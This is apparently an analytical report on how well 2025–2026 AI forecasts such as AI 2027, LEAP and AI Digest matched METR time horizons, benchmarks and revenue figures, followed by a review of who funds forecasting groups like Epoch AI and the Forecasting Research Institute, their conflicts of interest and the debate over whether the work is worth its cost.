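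The corrected line is the better test of the team's model, because it is what the model really implied in April 2025, but the published graph better tests what readers were told. The figure of 1.04 also depends on other choices, including which of the model's many simulated futures to treat as typical and how to adjust for METR's later changes to its tasks.

Some measures have no agreed outcome. One is how much AI speeds up software research, which the team has to estimate itself. In the first grading, this was well behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Nine months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Real progress and a change in the evidence could each explain part of that reversal.

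The story's prose is even harder to grade. The team judged most of it accurate, but admitted that some statements were already true when it wrote them. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and now thinks the lead is at most two months. The story also predicted that companies would frequently update their models, and one reader objected that "frequently" could mean every day or every few months. A forecasting platform would have rejected a question that had no rule for settling it.

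Ramez Naam, an outside critic, was far harsher in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared AI 2027 with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

Most of that gap has little to do with AI 2027. Naam found that estimates based on METR's measurements were also 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. AI 2027's figure is only about three times as long as those estimates, which puts it six or seven months ahead of them if horizons double every four months. Naam's comparison is therefore a serious warning against reading a time horizon as the length of job an AI could take over, but it is weaker evidence that AI 2027 is wrong about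 the trend.

### A forecast overtaken before the survey closed

Forecasts of time horizons also went out of date the fastest. LEAP's median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public expected 3. In early May, before the survey had closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, already past the public's forecast and just short of the experts'.

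In August METR's list still had no figures for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The year-end answer will almost certainly be well above 3.5 hours.

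The size of the miss suggests that the experts answered as if an older, slower trend had returned, though they may not have calculated the rate their answers implied. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means one doubling every seven months, roughly the average rate from 2019 to 2025. But horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, and at that rate the year-end figure would be about 6.4 hours.

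Cotra made a milder version of the same mistake with the 50% horizon. On 14 January the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was already much too low.

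The horizon measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) warns that the two-parameter curve it fits to each model's results can't fit both ends separately. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. A question about the doubling time, which AI Digest asks in its 2026 survey, is therefore a better test of a forecaster than one about the horizon on a given date.

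### Why do forecasters miss?

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collected forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own answers as a LEAP panellist:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
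| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most LEAP panellists) | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Almost everyone underestimated AI revenues and progress in mathematics, but some other forecasts were too high. AI 2027 and AI Digest's participants overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, and AI 2027 also overestimated company valuations. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output and employment so far.

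General scepticism about AI can't be the main explanation, because AI Digest's participants were far from sceptical and still underestimated revenue by half. Reliance on an outdated trend explains more. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued. LEAP's horizon forecasts fit this explanation, as does the jump in FrontierMath forecasts after people saw o3.

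Todd also blames a mistake about percentages. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress multiplies it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect the same number of extra points each year will guess far too low. This may have affected forecasts that looked several years ahead, but it doesn't explain AI Digest's results. The median forecasts implied that a model's odds of solving a problem would roughly triple on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. The odds actually rose 8.5-fold on Cybench and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters had a reasonable idea of the usual rate of progress, but they couldn't tell which benchmark's scores would rise faster.

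Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The out-of-date revenue figure supports this. Public concern is different because polling records existed, and they showed that almost nobody named technology as the country's main problem. Forecasters still expected a fivefold rise, probably because people who think about AI all day expect others to start doing so too.

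The largest errors came from assuming a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he thought there might be such a gap.

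Other supposed barriers may not fall as quickly. In its November update, METR also tested work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters have underestimated AI almost only on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so their record gives little reason to think they have underestimated its judgement too.

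### One good year and the next twenty

The benchmark results of the 2025 survey can't show whether human-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2030, because participants who expected it later predicted those results about as well as participants who expected it sooner. The first group scored slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). This undermines an inference that the AI Futures Project described after the survey. It observed that participants had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, and said that, taken naively, this suggested the world was on course for 2030.

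Accurate short-range forecasts often won't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. One forecaster might think time horizons will double every four months until AI can do everything, while another thinks they will do so until 2029 and then stall for lack of data. Their forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2028 are identical. Both could be right on hundreds of questions about those years without giving an observer any more reason to believe one over the other about 2046.

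A year's questions are also not fully independent tests, because one development can affect several of them. If AI companies find a better training method in March, scores on five benchmarks may rise by December, and everyone who expected fast progress will do well on all five. It takes many years, with both good and bad surprises, to distinguish skill from optimism that happened to be right. Twenty years of annual surveys would provide twenty tests of forecasting one year ahead, but only one of forecasting twenty years ahead.

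Better evidence will come slowly. AI Digest closed its 2026 survey on 25 January, but the questions run until the end of December, so the forecasts can't be scored until 2027. The XPT's next group of questions settles in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would count against both groups, but more heavily against the superforecasters.

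## Who pays for the forecasts, who uses them, and are they worth the money?

Published forecasts are hard to sell because anyone can read them without paying. Donors therefore cover most of the cost, and two matter far more than the rest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted about $48 million to Epoch AI and $18 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has given smaller sums to nearly every group in the field.

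### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI lists every donation of at least $70,000. The donations with stated amounts have totalled $50.1 million since June 2022, and 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. More than half of the remaining $2.2 million came from Jaan Tallinn or from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises him on grants.

A grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up almost half of what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, up 70% in a year. The grant would last four and a half years at the 2025 rate, but if spending kept growing by 70% a year and Epoch AI paid for everything from this grant from January 2027, the money would run out in the first half of 2028. No other donor on the list has a stated total of $1 million or more.

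A donor this important can affect research without asking for anything, because staff may avoid work that could put the next grant at risk. The two organisations also have personal ties. Cotra and Davidson, who made up half of Epoch AI's board in January 2026, had both written forecasting reports for Coefficient Giving.

Epoch AI's clients include the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic; the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia; and the British government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch doesn't list its fees, but it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It spends any profit on its own research.

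Subtracting Epoch AI's donations from its total funding doesn't reveal its client fees either. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and clients together, and its listed donations for that year come to almost $10 million. That would leave about $27,000 for each of its 13 commissioned projects, which is implausibly little, given that one of them was a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that university professors helped to write. Epoch AI probably spreads its large grants over several years in its accounts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from the companies it studies.

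Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, since an AI boom would probably also make its staff more expensive to keep. But Epoch AI also gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its charts of chip sales and data centres could add to that optimism. Its funding page doesn't give the size of the holding, so it's hard to tell how serious this conflict of interest is.

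### Who pays the other forecasters?

The largest known grant to the Forecasting Research Institute appears in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. The full list of known grants from this funder is:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support for three years, from February 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| General support for three years, from about December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
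| An expert panel on AI progress, for two years | $1,071,000 |
| A project for forecasters who disagree about AI risk | $150,000 |
| A benchmark for AI forecasters | $100,000 |
| A prize for the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | $75,000 |
| A study of past forecasts | $60,000 |

The AI Futures Project says its main backers are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor", whom it doesn't identify. In 2025 it sought between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to operate until the end of 2026. By September, it had received $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The donor's anonymity matters more than it would at a group that only collects data, because the project recommends that governments restrict the supply of AI chips, and readers can't check whether the donor would gain or lose from that.

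The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2.035 million in total support for the project, the largest sum on its list, including $500,000 that Tallinn would pay only if other donors matched it. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, publicly argued a year later that the project's newest forecasts were too early. The field's critics can therefore also be advisers to its funders, although this didn't stop Mowshowitz from criticising the project.

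In the same round, the fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, $548,000 for METR, $170,000 for the organisation behind AI Digest and $103,000 for Forethought. Including Epoch AI, Tallinn has directly supported six of the eight main groups. He has also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosts a seventh, AI Impacts. He and Coefficient Giving also pay for a lot of work on preventing AI catastrophes, which probably helps to explain why the field asks far more about superintelligence than about topics such as fraud.

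### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved OpenAI, which commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark from it. Mathematicians outside Epoch AI contributed to the benchmark. In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that the organisation had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they explicitly asked, and called this a mistake. A mathematician who would have refused to help OpenAI might therefore have helped it unknowingly.

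OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the benchmark, and Sevilla conceded that this had reduced confidence in its models' scores. Forecasters answering AI Digest's 2025 survey had already relied on the score OpenAI announced for o3. The access made it hard to rule out that OpenAI had trained its models on the problems, though it doesn't prove that the company did so. Even honest testing by Epoch AI could not remove this weakness, because it was in the contract.

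Epoch AI then adopted new rules for future benchmarks. It will own the benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by letting any company use them for a fee. It plans to disclose the funders to every contributor, and will name them publicly when it releases a benchmark.

These rules came too late for FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, which Epoch AI completed for OpenAI in 2025. Two of its 50 problems are public and 20 form a private holdout set. A model that had trained on the other 28 should do noticeably worse on the holdout problems. But the two sets are so small that, for a model that can solve about half of such problems, a gap of up to 29 percentage points between them would be within the normal range of chance.

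Epoch AI still works for the companies whose models it tests. In 2025 xAI and Google DeepMind paid it to assess their models' mathematical ability, and in 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data. A tester has a reason to please a company that pays for its own assessment, much as credit-rating agencies do with the banks whose products they rate. Epoch AI now discloses these contracts, so readers can at least compare its results with those of testers those companies didn't pay.

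### The staff who left to automate work

By June 2025, Epoch AI's co-founder and associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, and three other employees had left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to automate jobs. Donors who worried about rapid AI progress had helped fund expertise that the four would now use to speed it up. A researcher who hopes to start such a company might also prefer projects that would be useful to it, which could have affected Epoch's earlier work.

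Sevilla answered that Epoch AI doesn't exist to create companies, but that it employs people with very different beliefs and expects some to leave and act on those beliefs. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch AI may negotiate a fair price with former staff who want to make money from work they did there.

This is a good answer to the charge that Epoch AI serves one side, because people who all shared a funder's views would be unlikely to go on to do such different things. It doesn't help a donor who thinks Mechanize will do harm, since no payment for old work would undo that harm. Coefficient Giving evidently considered the risk acceptable, because it made its largest grant to Epoch AI more than a year later.

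### Who uses the results?

Open Philanthropy had funded forecasting since 2015 and made it a separate programme in 2023. It said the main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. Attracting a large audience isn't enough to achieve that. Epoch AI's website had 987,000 users in 2025, and Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work, including one by the US Federal Reserve. AI 2027 attracted about a million visitors. Some of these readers may have acted differently as a result, but the totals don't measure how many.

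Accounts from users are more informative:

| User | What it used | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI's estimates | Inputs to an analysis of timelines that informs its AI grants |
| Coefficient Giving | The XPT | Helped to prompt a call for better AI benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind | The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index | Helps it to understand its internal models |
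| Players in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises | About 35 sessions | Two people reported changing career plans |

The call for benchmarks is the clearest case of a forecast affecting an institution's decision. Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, described it in a reply to Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). Participants in the XPT expected AI to do so well on most existing benchmarks that the tests would soon stop being useful. They also thought progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings had played a part in its decision to pay for better benchmarks, and it cited the tournament when it announced the call.

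Open Philanthropy later gave the institute the $100,000 for a forecasting benchmark through a request for tests of AI agents on important real-world tasks, which seems to be the same call. The sum is small and the project may well have deserved it, but the grant is a reason to want an account of the decision from someone with no stake in it.

Google DeepMind's use of the method is also better evidence than a citation, because its staff spend time applying it. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, told Epoch AI that the method supports a wide variety of decisions, but didn't name any. His colleagues were trying to extend it to forecast dangerous abilities, and he wasn't yet sure that they would use the result.

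Less is known about governments. Britain and the EU have paid Epoch AI for advice, and its staff have briefed members of the US Congress. Officials who pay for advice presumably expect to use it, but no decision is known to have changed as a result. Epoch AI doesn't claim to have shaped any particular law, even among those that apply above a certain amount of training compute, where one might expect to see its influence. It mentions such thresholds only as an example of what it could analyse.

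Most of the praise for Epoch AI comes from its own survey of users, and it published only a selection of the replies. People who found its work useless had little reason to reply. Coefficient Giving and Google DeepMind had also paid for the work they praised, so they had a reason to think the money well spent. An equally specific account from a user who paid nothing, describing what changed after they used the work, would be more convincing.

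### The argument over $100 million

Marcus Abramovitch thinks donors in the effective altruism movement should stop paying for forecasting. He holds this view even though he would gain status if people thought forecasting more useful, since he was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and has made money on prediction markets. He estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that supporters should be able to show clear benefits for that much money, as funders of malaria nets can point to about 200,000 lives saved.

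Abramovitch thinks forecasters started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems it might solve. Correcting a probability from 57% to 53% feels like useful work but may change nothing. He adds that if forecasts were valuable, donors would spend most of their forecasting money on answers to important questions. Instead, much of it has gone to platforms and software.

Abramovitch's cost estimate is rough. He took it from grant databases and wrongly listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy that earns most of its money from clients, as receiving millions in grants. He accepted the Swift Centre's correction. One commenter put the grants from Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme at $15.9 million in 2025, but up to $10.1 million of that may be the three-year grant to the Forecasting Research Institute. The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Including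 Epoch AI, which Abramovitch doesn't mention, would add almost $50 million.

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, had already announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The announcement came in an update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, through which it had planned to award $8 million to $10 million. It now expected to support fewer projects. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes, where forecasting projects presumably compete with other work on AI for funding.

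Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving agreed with Abramovitch. Its later grant to Epoch AI, made in October, is better evidence of its priorities. That grant was about 1.4 times as large as everything the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving seems less interested in forecasting as a general method than it was, but still willing to pay a great deal for data about AI.

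### The defence, and its limits

Rosenberg began his reply by disclosing that he is the institute's chief executive and co-founder. He wrote that its work had informed AI companies' policies on handling more capable models, and that it had advised senior US national security officials, but he could not share most of the details. These claims deserve some weight, because it would be risky to make false ones in front of funders and partners. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts changed a policy or only supported what a company already intended to do.

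Forecasts that do influence decisions might still be harmful. Abramovitch suspected that helping AI companies with their decisions does more harm than good. Superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, so a company that relied on their forecasts might adopt its safeguards too late.

Rosenberg conceded much of this. He had been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI's capabilities, and was unsure whether forecasting research would prove useful enough. But he objected to the comparison with malaria nets, because groups that publish data or advise on policy have widespread effects that are hard to measure. He would instead compare his institute with Epoch AI or a think tank. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show that any of these groups is worth its cost, and Rosenberg finds most evaluations of think tanks disappointing.

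His best argument is that forecasts can help governments choose economic advisers. Governments may soon spend billions of dollars responding to AI's effects on jobs and growth, and will probably ask economists for advice. If the economists have already put their forecasts on record, officials can later see who was right. A study costs very little compared with that spending. But most of the benefit is still to come, and it depends on officials checking the record.

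Some other participants partly agreed with Abramovitch. A representative of the Swift Centre agreed that donors had spent too much on platforms and research, but thought they had neglected the most useful part, working directly with decision-makers. His centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. A Swift Centre forecaster asked why AI 2027 didn't count as a success, since it had clearly affected public debate.

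An employee of Founders Pledge, which has made several forecasting grants, doubted that more precise probabilities were worth buying, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. But almost everyone interviewed during this employee's investigation of a grant to a security think tank valued the process of forecasting more than the resulting probability. To make a forecast, colleagues have to agree on a clear question and find out exactly where they disagree. If that is the main benefit, an organisation has to do some forecasting itself, because reading a published median provides little of it.

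Abramovitch also suggested that asking three smart people would be more useful than consulting a crowd. A researcher who studies forecasts of social science experiments replied that this is forecasting too, and that research shows how to do it better. In the researcher's own work, averaging people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, which together would leave roughly a sixth of the original error. Averaging just five forecasts gave much of the benefit. This supports small panels and some of the research behind them, but also gives reason to doubt that large platforms are worth their extra cost.

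### What evidence would decide it?

Both sides could agree on a simple calculation. For a donor or government choosing how to spend a budget, the benefit of a forecast is roughly:

benefit = budget × share of it that the forecast redirects × improvement in what that money achieves

Suppose a funder has $500 million to spend on AI policy, and values the results in dollars:

| Share redirected | Improvement | Benefit |
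|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% better | $5 million |
| 1% | 20% better | $1 million |
| 5% | 20% worse | −$5 million |

In the first case, one funder's better choices would be worth as much as Epoch AI spent in all of 2025. In the last case, the forecast is just as influential but does harm. Abramovitch and Rosenberg disagree about the second and third terms of the formula, and neither has measured them. Citations can't replace those measurements, because they don't show how much money moved or whether it moved to something better.

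The share redirected is the easier of the two to measure. A grant-maker could write down its plans before seeing a forecast, then record what it did afterwards. For confidential work, an independent reviewer could inspect the records and publish only the number of decisions that changed. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests such access is possible, although the reviewer would need more freedom to publish the evidence.

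A funder would need an experiment to find out whether the changes were improvements. Coefficient Giving's staff already predict the results of many of their grants. The organisation could give a panel's forecasts to staff considering a random half of its proposals, then compare how well the two sets of grants turned out. The researcher on social science forecasts was planning a randomised trial of whether forecasts affect decisions in that field. Such a trial would be slow and imprecise for AI grants, because there are few large ones and people disagree about which grants succeeded.

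Forecasting gets a mixed result on Abramovitch's own test, which is whether anyone will pay for it. Investors and AI companies buy advice from Epoch AI, and the Swift Centre gets most of its income from such work, so some forecasting is clearly worth its price to somebody. But private buyers pay only for what benefits them. An investment firm would pay to learn which chip maker will grow fastest, but no single buyer has much reason to fund a public database that helps a thousand people a little. Donations make the most sense for public work of this kind, although its benefits are also the hardest to count.

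Costs may soon fall too, as Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Officials could then ask about the exact policy they are considering and give the AI confidential documents that a public panel can't see. If they still ignored the forecasts, that would suggest price hadn't been the main obstacle.
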